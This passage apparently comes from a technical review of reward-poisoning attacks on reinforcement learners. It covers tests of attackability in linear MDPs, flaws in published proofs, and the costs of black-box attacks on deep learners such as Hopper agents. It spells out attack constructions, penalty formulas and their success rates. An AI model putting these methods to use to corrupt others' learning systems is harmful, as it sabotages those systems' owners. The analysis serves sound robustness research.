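They also sketch how to apply the test to episodic reinforcement learning when the attacker knows the transition probabilities. They treat each policy as an action whose parts are the rewards it can collect. In the previous section's two-state example, with every episode starting in s1, the test again gives the target a lead of 0.25.

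### The test for environments with many states

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the linear-bandit test to linear Markov decision processes. In these environments, each state–action pair has d features, written φ(s, a), and its expected reward at step h is φ(s, a)·θ_h. The next state is drawn from a mixture of d fixed distributions over states, with the features as weights. A tabular environment is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

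Taking an action whose features are the average of two others' is then equivalent to choosing between those two with a fair coin toss. Its reward and its probability of leading to each state are the averages of theirs, so its long-run value is too, whatever the attacker does to the rewards. As with film C, it can't be better than both.

The test chooses a set of false reward weights θ†_h for each step so as to

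maximise m, subject to

Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†_h(s, a) + m for every action a other than π†(s),

φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h,

‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d.

Here Q† is the long-run value under the false rewards. The inequality requires the target action's Q† to exceed that of every other action by at least m. The equality means that the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target policy. Both constraints apply only at the states and steps that the target policy visits. At unvisited states, the attacker may change any reward, including those for actions the target policy prescribes. The limit on ‖θ†_h‖ keeps the false rewards on a similar scale to the true ones. Since Q† is linear in the false weights, this is a convex program, and standard software can solve it for a moderate number of states.

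Under Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' theorem, the target policy is attackable exactly when the best lead, m*, is positive. For the two-state example with mixed starts, the program gives the lead of −0.1 mentioned earlier only if the size limit is replaced by a requirement that rewards stay between 0 and 1.

### Why a positive margin should be enough

If m* is positive, the attacker uses the false weights from the program as a fixed false reward function. As in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack, the learner then departs from the target in at most as many episodes as its regret divided by m*, so the total cost is o(T).

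The size of m* still matters in a run of ordinary length. With a regret of 1,000 after a million episodes, an m* of 0.1 limits the learner to 10,000 departures from the target policy. An m* of 0.001 allows a million departures, one for every episode, so the bound guarantees nothing even though the target counts as attackable under the theorem.

The argument also has a gap. The program calculates the value of a departure as if the learner followed the target policy afterwards, even at states the target never visits. No constraint makes the target action best at those states, so the learner may do better there by taking another action.

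In an example two-step task, poisoned rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The target action at the start is to go left, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to room U or room V with equal probability. Each room has only one action, which gives 0.2 in U and 0.6 in V, so going left is worth 0.4 on average. Going right leads to room W, where the target policy is to rest but the learner can also work. Working in W has the same features as the action in V, so its reward must also be 0.6 unless the attacker changes V's reward.

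The program assumes that a learner in W would rest. The attacker can set the rewards for going right and for resting to 0, which gives m* = 0.4. But a learner that goes right and then works earns at least 0.6, so it will not settle on going left. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note, when discussing attackers who would accept any of several policies, that an attack can fail if the learner is drawn to states outside the target's path. Valuing each unvisited state by its best action would correct the test, and the program would remain convex.

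### Why a negative margin protects one learner

The proof of the theorem's other half requires one no-regret learner that resists every attack whose contamination is o(T). It uses LSVI-UCB, an optimistic learner that works backwards from the last step of an episode and estimates long-run values from features by regression.

Suppose such an attack made LSVI-UCB follow the target in all but o(T) episodes. The learner would then take every action on the target's path a number of times proportional to T. At the last step, genuine rewards for those actions would far outweigh the attacker's o(T) changes, so the learner's estimates along the path would approach the true values. The estimates one step earlier depend on these and on more genuine rewards, so they would also approach the true values, and so on back to the first step.

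In a late episode where the learner chooses the target policy, the target action's estimate plus its bonus must be at least as high as any other action's at each state on the path. The target action's bonus is almost zero by then, so its estimate alone must be at least as high as the others, apart from a vanishing error. The proof converts the learner's fitted weights into reward weights and corrects them so that the target's rewards are exactly the true ones. The corrected weights satisfy the program's constraints with a lead that is at worst slightly below zero, and the shortfall vanishes as T grows. Therefore, if m* is negative, no such attack exists.

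The proof uses a slightly modified version of LSVI-UCB that penalises large weights more heavily over time. This is meant to keep the fitted weights within the program's size limit, but it raises the regret bound from order √T to order T^(3/4).

The proof requires the length of each fitted weight vector to stay below 1/(2S), where S is the number of states, and even this penalty can't ensure that. In a table with two states, the limit is 0.25, but a learner needs a weight of 0.6 to correctly estimate a reward of 0.6.

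Rangi and colleagues prove a √T upper bound for episodic tasks that raises the same difficulty, because it holds for every target policy when rewards are unbounded. Tabular environments are linear, so no target policy in them can be robust against an attacker who may report arbitrarily large penalties. The theorem's classification of a target as robust therefore makes sense only for attackers who respect the size limit.

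### When the best margin is exactly zero

Film C has an m* of zero, and LinUCB never recommends it. Not every target with an m* of zero is robust, contrary to Wang and colleagues' theorem.

We can keep the features from their example, (0, 1) for the target and (1, 2) and (−1, 2) for the rivals, but change the true weights to (1, 0). The target's reward is then 0 and the rivals' rewards are 1 and −1. Since r is 0, m* is also 0. If the attacker reports −δ for the target and −2δ for both rivals, these rewards fit the weights (0, −δ), and the target leads by δ.

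LinUCB's regret is of order √T, so it takes at most about √T/δ off-target steps, each adding about 1 to the attack cost. Lowering the target's reward adds another δT. With δ = T^(−1/4), both parts are of order T^(3/4), so the total cost grows more slowly than T. Over 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, δ is 0.01 and each part is about a million, or 1 per cent of the number of steps. Ma and Zhou's attack on bandit targets at the worst possible reward has the same rate because it also breaks the tie with a tiny change to the target's reward.

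Wang and colleagues' proof misses this attack because it assumes the poisoning's effect on the target's estimate shrinks faster than the rivals' bonuses. That assumption holds if the total contamination is below about √T, but it can fail for larger totals that are still o(T).

For many-state environments, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues handle the case m* = 0 separately. They argue that a successful attack would give the program a solution with a positive lead. However, they consider only edits the program allows, which never change the target's rewards on its path. In the two-state example, if staying in s1 gave 0.3 instead of 0.25, the best lead with rewards between 0 and 1 would be zero. Raising the reward for staying in s1 by a vanishing amount would then install the target at sublinear cost. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave the zero case out of their theorem because the outcome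 depends on how the learner breaks ties.

### Does the theorem recover the threshold Δ3?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present Zhang and colleagues' threshold Δ3 as a special case of their theorem. They replace the size limit with a bound of Δ on each change and give the formula quoted earlier for the largest margin, m* = 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ). If the formula were correct, no attack could succeed below Δ3, and the threshold would be necessary as well as sufficient. The five-state chain discussed earlier rules this out, since Δ3 is 0.132 there and a fixed edit works at any Δ above about 0.103.

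The theorem in their appendix is more modest and says only that a successful attack exists when Δ is above Δ3. Its proof starts from Zhang and colleagues' limit on how far poisoned estimates can drift, and derives

m ≤ 2Δ/(1 − γ) − 2Δ3/(1 + γ).

This is an upper limit on the lead, and it reaches zero at Δ = (1 − γ)Δ3/(1 + γ), which is Δ2, below which the attacker is certain to fail. The formula for m* does not follow from this limit, so the band between Δ2 and Δ3 is still undecided after the appendix.

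The two results also address different questions. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the attacker can install the target at all, and their construction raises the target action's reward. The program tests whether the attacker can install the target cheaply, so it does not allow raising that reward.

In a bandit where A gives 1 and the target B gives 0.5, Δ3 is 0.25. At Δ = 0.3, the attacker can lower A to 0.7 and raise B to 0.8, which gives B the lead of 0.1 that the formula predicts. If the attacker leaves B at 0.5, B still trails by at least 0.2. So the attacker can install B only by continuing to change B's reward, and the cost grows linearly with T. Avoiding that linear growth requires a Δ above 0.5.

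### Tests on simulated control tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theorem's predictions on three standard simulated tasks: teaching a two-legged robot to run (Half-Cheetah), getting a car out of a valley (MountainCar), and swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it (Pendulum). None of these environments is linear, so the researchers used contrastive representation learning (CTRL) to train a neural network to produce features under which rewards and transitions are approximately linear.

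Training is random, so repeated runs on the same task produced different features. The researchers solved the program for each set of features until they had 100 environments predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust for each task. In each environment, an attacker who knew the features, rewards and transitions then attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

To judge the cost, they fitted a straight line to the total contamination in the first 500 episodes and checked whether later totals fell below it. They also checked whether the learner ended up doing roughly what the attacker wanted.

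| Task | Target behaviour | Vulnerable: cost fell below the line | Vulnerable: target behaviour reached | Robust: cost stayed above the line | Robust: target behaviour not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

By these measures, attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the environments predicted to be vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95 per cent of those predicted to be robust. The sign of m* therefore helps predict whether this attack will succeed, even when the environment is only approximately linear.

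The evidence is stronger for the vulnerable verdicts than for the robust ones. One successful attack shows that a target can be installed, but a robust verdict means that every cheap attack fails, and these trials used only the attack derived from the program. A different attack might have succeeded in more of the environments judged robust.

Both measures are also loose. If an attack cost 10 per episode for the first 500 episodes and 9 per episode after that, its total cost would fall below the line while still growing linearly. In MountainCar, the behaviour test requires only that the car's average position be to the left of its start, so a car that climbed neither hill could pass. In a fourth task, the grid game FrozenLake, the researchers counted the attack as a success if the learner did not reach its original goal, which would also be true of a learner that had learned nothing.

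Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped some training runs early and tuned the settings by hand to get enough vulnerable and robust environments, so the equal numbers of the two do not indicate how common each kind is.

### One task, two verdicts

Every trial used the same Half-Cheetah physics and the same aim of making it run backwards, but m* was positive for some sets of learned features and not for others. The test result is therefore a property of the learned features rather than the task, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that it may not hold for the original environment.

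Even without approximation error, two descriptions of the same environment can lead to opposite test results. C is robust if the three films are described by their shares of action and comedy, but attackable if each film has its own feature. Both descriptions give the correct mean rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, but they differ in which false rewards a learner could come to believe.

A designer could in principle protect a learner by choosing features that place unwanted actions between others. But the designer would need to know which actions an attacker might want the learner to take, and the true rewards would have to fit the same pattern. If C's true reward were 0.95, a learner limited to the two shares could not represent it alongside the rewards of A and B, and might never find that C is the best film.

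Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also measured how easily errors in the inputs change the test's result. They generated linear environments with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features, added random noise to one input at a time, and solved the program again. With the largest noise on the reward weights (a standard deviation of 0.2), the sign of m* stayed the same in at least 98 per cent of environments where m* was more than 0.1 from zero, and in 60 per cent of those where it was closer. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even a little noise in the features often did.

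## What does it cost the attacker not to know the environment?

The attacks on learners that move between states have so far relied on a white-box attacker, which knows the environment and can calculate exactly how far to lower each reward. In a bandit, a black-box attacker can easily estimate the mean rewards from the rewards it intercepts. With many states, it also needs to know where each action leads, because a learner may accept a penalty now to reach better rewards later.

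An attacker that doesn't know the environment can gather data about it first, or it can make the penalties so large that the attack works whatever the transition probabilities are. Gathering data raises the total contamination, while larger penalties make individual reward changes easier to notice.

### Using some learners to explore

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* considers an attacker who faces L learners one after another, such as virtual assistants that each learn separately. Each learner spends T steps in the same environment. The attacker initially knows neither the environment nor the learners' algorithms, but assumes that every algorithm is no-regret.

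The attack, called U2, uses the first few learners only to collect data. The attacker replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, so no action is better than any other. If a learner rarely tried some action, its data would look almost the same whether that action was slightly better or slightly worse than the rest, and it would choose wrongly in one of those cases. A learner that reliably finds near-best policies therefore has to try every action in every state many times. The attacker sees the genuine rewards and next states, so it learns about the environment from this exploration.

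The attacker then considers every environment that fits its data. It lowers the reward for each non-target action by enough to make the target policy best in all of these environments, and applies these cuts to all the remaining learners.

A coin toss differs from any reward between 0 and 1 by 0.5 on average, so each exploring learner costs about 0.5T. The number of exploring learners grows at most like log L. If the learners' regret is of order √T, each of the other learners costs order √T. Rangi and colleagues therefore derive a total cost of order T log L + L√T. The extra cost per learner is of order (T log L)/L, which shrinks as L grows.

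Suppose each learner runs for a million steps and a white-box attack costs 1,500 per learner, as in the earlier example with states X and Y. Suppose also that the attacker needs 30 exploring learners when L is 1,000, and that this number grows like log L.

| Learners, L | Exploring learners | Extra cost per learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 2,000 |
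| 1,000,000 | 60 | 30 |

With 10,000 learners, ignorance roughly doubles the cost of the attack. With a million, it adds 2 per cent.

U2's own rule for when to stop exploring requires much more exploration than this example. For L = 1,000 learners in an environment with five states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, noise of size 1 and γ = 0.9, the rule requires at least 1.7 billion observations of every state–action pair to bring each cut within 0.1 of the white-box one. If each learner ran for a million steps, divided evenly among the pairs, collecting these observations would take about 17,000 runs, so all 1,000 learners would finish before the attack began. The theorem shows how the cost grows, but it is of little use for populations of ordinary size.

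U2 does not suit a single learner because it would use that learner's whole run for coin-toss rewards, at an attack cost proportional to T, and leave no other learner to steer. Even for a very precise learner, the theorem's bound on the number of exploring learners is at least 24 if the attack is to succeed with probability 0.8. Nor would the guarantee on off-target steps cover a switch to the attack partway through a run, because it assumes that the learner faces one reward function from the start, and by then the learner would already hold thousands of records of coin tosses.

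An attacker that has watched other learners in the same environment can skip the exploration phase. Its reward cuts are then larger than a white-box attacker's by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of observations of the least-observed state–action pair. But N may stay small, because unattacked learners soon stop taking poor actions.

### Penalties larger than any possible gain

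Rangi and colleagues attack a single learner without estimating any transition probabilities. Their attacker keeps a range of plausible values for each mean reward. Whenever the learner takes a non-target action at step h of an H-step episode, the attacker reports

(lowest plausible mean of the target action) − m − (H − h) × (highest plausible mean − lowest plausible mean),

where the last bracket covers all actions in all states. Since H − h steps remain, no deviation can gain more future reward than the last term takes away. The target action is therefore better by at least m, wherever the other action leads.

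In the earlier two-state example, staying gives a reward of 0.25 in s1 and 0.6 in s2, switching gives 1 in either state, and the target policy is to always stay. The table shows the reward that each of three attackers, using a margin of 0.1, would report when the learner switches from s1 at the first of ten steps.

| What the attacker knows | Reported reward | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rewards and transitions | −3.0 | 4.0 |
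| Mean rewards only | −6.6 | 7.6 |
| Only that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 | −9.1 | 10.1 |

The second row uses Rangi and colleagues' formula with perfect estimates. The third uses it for an attacker who never updates its estimates, a variant they do not discuss. An attacker who knows only the normal range makes a change about two and a half times as large as the white-box attacker's.

For a learner with regret of order √T·H^α over T episodes, their Theorem 3 bounds the total contamination by

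Õ(√T · H^(α+1) · (m + √log(HTSA))/m),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. The exponent α, which is at least 1, describes how the learner's regret grows with the length of an episode. As before, dividing the regret by m gives a bound on off-target steps. The additional factor of H comes from the size of the penalty, which has to outweigh gains over all the remaining steps.

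The term √log(HTSA) reflects the attacker's uncertainty about the mean rewards. This uncertainty never disappears, because a successful attack keeps the learner away from non-target actions, so the attacker gets few observations of them. Rangi and colleagues calculate that the black-box attack costs only a factor of order √log T more than the white-box attack. With two states, two actions and ten steps, √log(HTSA) is 4.2 for a million episodes and 5.6 for a trillion. Repeating the attack for L learners costs order L√T, which removes U2's T log L term.

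The theorem uses the learner's regret when nobody attacks it. Under the attack, rewards fall far below their normal range and shift as the attacker's estimates improve, so a learner designed for fixed rewards in a known range may not keep the same regret guarantee. The attacker could prevent the shifting by using the fixed penalties in the table's last row, but the rewards would still be extreme. A range check would flag all three rewards in the table, though the first is closest to the normal range.

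### A single learner and rewards between 0 and 1

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study a black-box attacker who faces one learner and must keep poisoned rewards between 0 and 1. The environment is a linear Markov decision process whose features the attacker knows. Their attack has two stages and a total cost of order T^(3/4) over T episodes.

During the first T₁ episodes, the attacker replaces all rewards, including those for target actions, to make the target policy look best. It chooses the false rewards from the features alone, then corrects them using estimates of the future value each action leads to. This stage requires a lot of tampering because the attacker may have to change the reward at every step. But it gets the learner to begin following the target policy, so the attacker can record the genuine rewards that this policy earns.

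In the second stage, the attacker uses these records to estimate how large a penalty each non-target action needs. It then stops replacing the target's rewards, except to make a limited correction for the false rewards it gave earlier.

Theorem 5.1 bounds the total cost, up to logarithms, by

HT₁ + d^(3/2)H^(5/2)S · (√(T·T₁) + T/√T₁),

where d is the number of features. A longer first stage leaves the learner with more misleading records, which increases √(T·T₁). A shorter one gives the attacker less accurate estimates, which increases T/√T₁. The two terms are equal when T₁ = √T, and both are then T^(3/4). Over 100 million episodes, that means a first stage of 10,000 episodes and terms of a million each, compared with 10,000 for a white-box attack of order √T.

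The bound's leading factor is 200,000 with 20 states, 10 features and ten-step episodes. No attack can change rewards by more than 10 per episode, so even if the hidden constants are 1, the bound is no tighter than that limit until T reaches about 10¹⁷.

The theorem also has demanding conditions:

- The learner must be an optimistic, model-based one of the UCRL type, whereas Rangi and colleagues allow any learner with regret of order √T.
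- The attacker must work within a set of "certified" states that the learner starts in and can never leave, whatever it does. The attacker therefore has to know which states are reachable, although it does not know the transition probabilities.
- The recorded episodes must cover enough different features. In a tabular environment, records of target actions contain no information about the alternatives.
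- The learner's regret in the second stage must stay within a stated bound, even though the first stage trained it on different rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume this bound instead of proving it, so they leave open the same difficulty that prevents U2 from switching partway through a run.

The proof also contains an error. The second stage of the attack subtracts a penalty from each non-target reward and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that clipping can only lower a reward, but clipping raises any reward that the penalty has pushed below 0. In the two-state example with two-step episodes, the attack works only if the reward for switching from s1 falls below −0.1. Clipping raises that reward to 0, so the attack fails even if the attacker's estimates are perfect. The theorem therefore needs the further condition that no penalty pushes a reward below 0.

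The procedure returns "non-attackable" if it finds no suitable false rewards for the first stage, if it can't confirm in time that they work, or if it finds no suitable penalties for the second stage. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out that this result does not rule out an attack. An attack might still succeed with a different set of certified states, a wider class of false rewards, or rewards that change over time. The procedure could return the same result for film C, which no false rewards can make the best choice for a learner that uses the features, and for a target on which the attacker had too little data.

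### Attacks on deep learners

For learners that use neural networks, the evidence comes mainly from experiments. Xu and colleagues gave their attacker no knowledge of the learner's algorithm or the environment's dynamics, and little memory or computing power. They also limited the size of each change to the reward, the total change within an episode, and the number of poisoned steps in the whole run. The attacker aimed to make even the best policy found during training perform badly.

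They tested two attacks, both based on a randomly generated policy. The evasion attack penalises actions close to those of the random policy, so that the learner avoids them. If one of the penalised actions is essential in some state, the learner may never find a good policy. The inducing attack penalises actions far from those of the random policy, to push the learner towards it. As a baseline, they also changed rewards at random times.

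One task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to move forward. Training lasted 600,000 steps. The attacker could change each reward by at most 25, and the changes in an episode could total at most 2,500. The table shows the return of the best policy found, averaged over ten runs, for two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3. Without an attack, the return was 3,496 for SAC and 3,502 for TD3.

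| Limit on share of steps poisoned | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing | SAC, random times | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing | TD3, random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,468 | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,580 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 3,489 | 3,414 | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,524 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 2,224 | 3,355 | 159 | 963 | 3,482 |
| 2% | 55 | 2,901 | 3,492 | 23 | 1,501 | 3,021 |

Poisoning 2 per cent of steps with the evasion attack reduced the return by more than 98 per cent for both algorithms. The attack changed at most 12,000 rewards by 25 each, or 300,000 in total. This is about a seventh of the roughly 2.1 million that a policy with a return of 3,500 per thousand-step episode would collect over all 600,000 steps.

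Each change was large, however. Across the eight tasks, the limit on each change was between three and seven times the difference between the best and worst policies' average reward per step. Xu and colleagues intended to keep the limit per episode below the difference between the best and worst returns, but in MountainCar the limit they list is twice that difference. The attacks also sometimes failed, for example against one version of deep Q-learning in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task.

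*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes a related attack on learners that train from a stored dataset, with limits on both the change to each record and the total change. The attacker does not know the learner's algorithm. It looks for good and bad policies that the dataset covers, then alters the rewards to make the good ones look bad and vice versa.

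### Lowering performance is easier than choosing the policy

An attacker who only wants the learner to perform poorly can accept any bad policy, and can find one without knowing the environment because a random policy is usually bad. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that their attacks cannot install a chosen policy.

The Hopper results suggest how much harder that goal may be. With 2 per cent of steps poisoned, SAC kept more than four-fifths of its return under the inducing attack, which targets one particular policy, but almost none under the evasion attack. The comparison is indirect, because Xu and colleagues measured returns, not how closely the learner followed the random policy. Results also varied widely between runs, which may be why the inducing attack did less damage at 2 per cent than at 1 per cent.

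Xu and Singh (2025) take on the harder goal in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They report that an attacker with a limited budget can lead learners to various target policies on popular simulated tasks. An earlier version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simple penalty that the attacker can apply without knowing the true rewards. The attacker subtracts from the reward Δ times the distance between the learner's action and the target action, scaled so that the largest possible distance is 1.

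The theorem in that version assumes that the target is the best policy under the penalised rewards and that, with probability at least 1 − p, the average distance between the learner's actions and the best ones is at most δ. The total contamination is then at most (δ + p)TΔ. With δ + p = 0.05 and Δ = 10, the bound is 300,000 over 600,000 steps. Unlike the bounds for no-regret learners, this bound grows linearly with T unless δ and p shrink as T grows.

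A black-box attacker can't check in advance whether Δ is large enough to make the target the best policy. If genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last H steps, and actions are either on or off target, any Δ above H is certain to be enough, by the same reasoning as in Rangi and colleagues' attack. With 200 steps per episode, that guarantee requires penalties more than 200 times the width of the normal reward range. A smaller Δ may work, but the attacker has to find out by trying it.

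In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) instead adjust the attack as data arrive, without a separate exploration phase. Their attacker alters both the rewards and the next states that the learner observes, and tries to keep these changes small. It needs to know which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. They tested the attack in a maze, a much smaller problem than the robot tasks.
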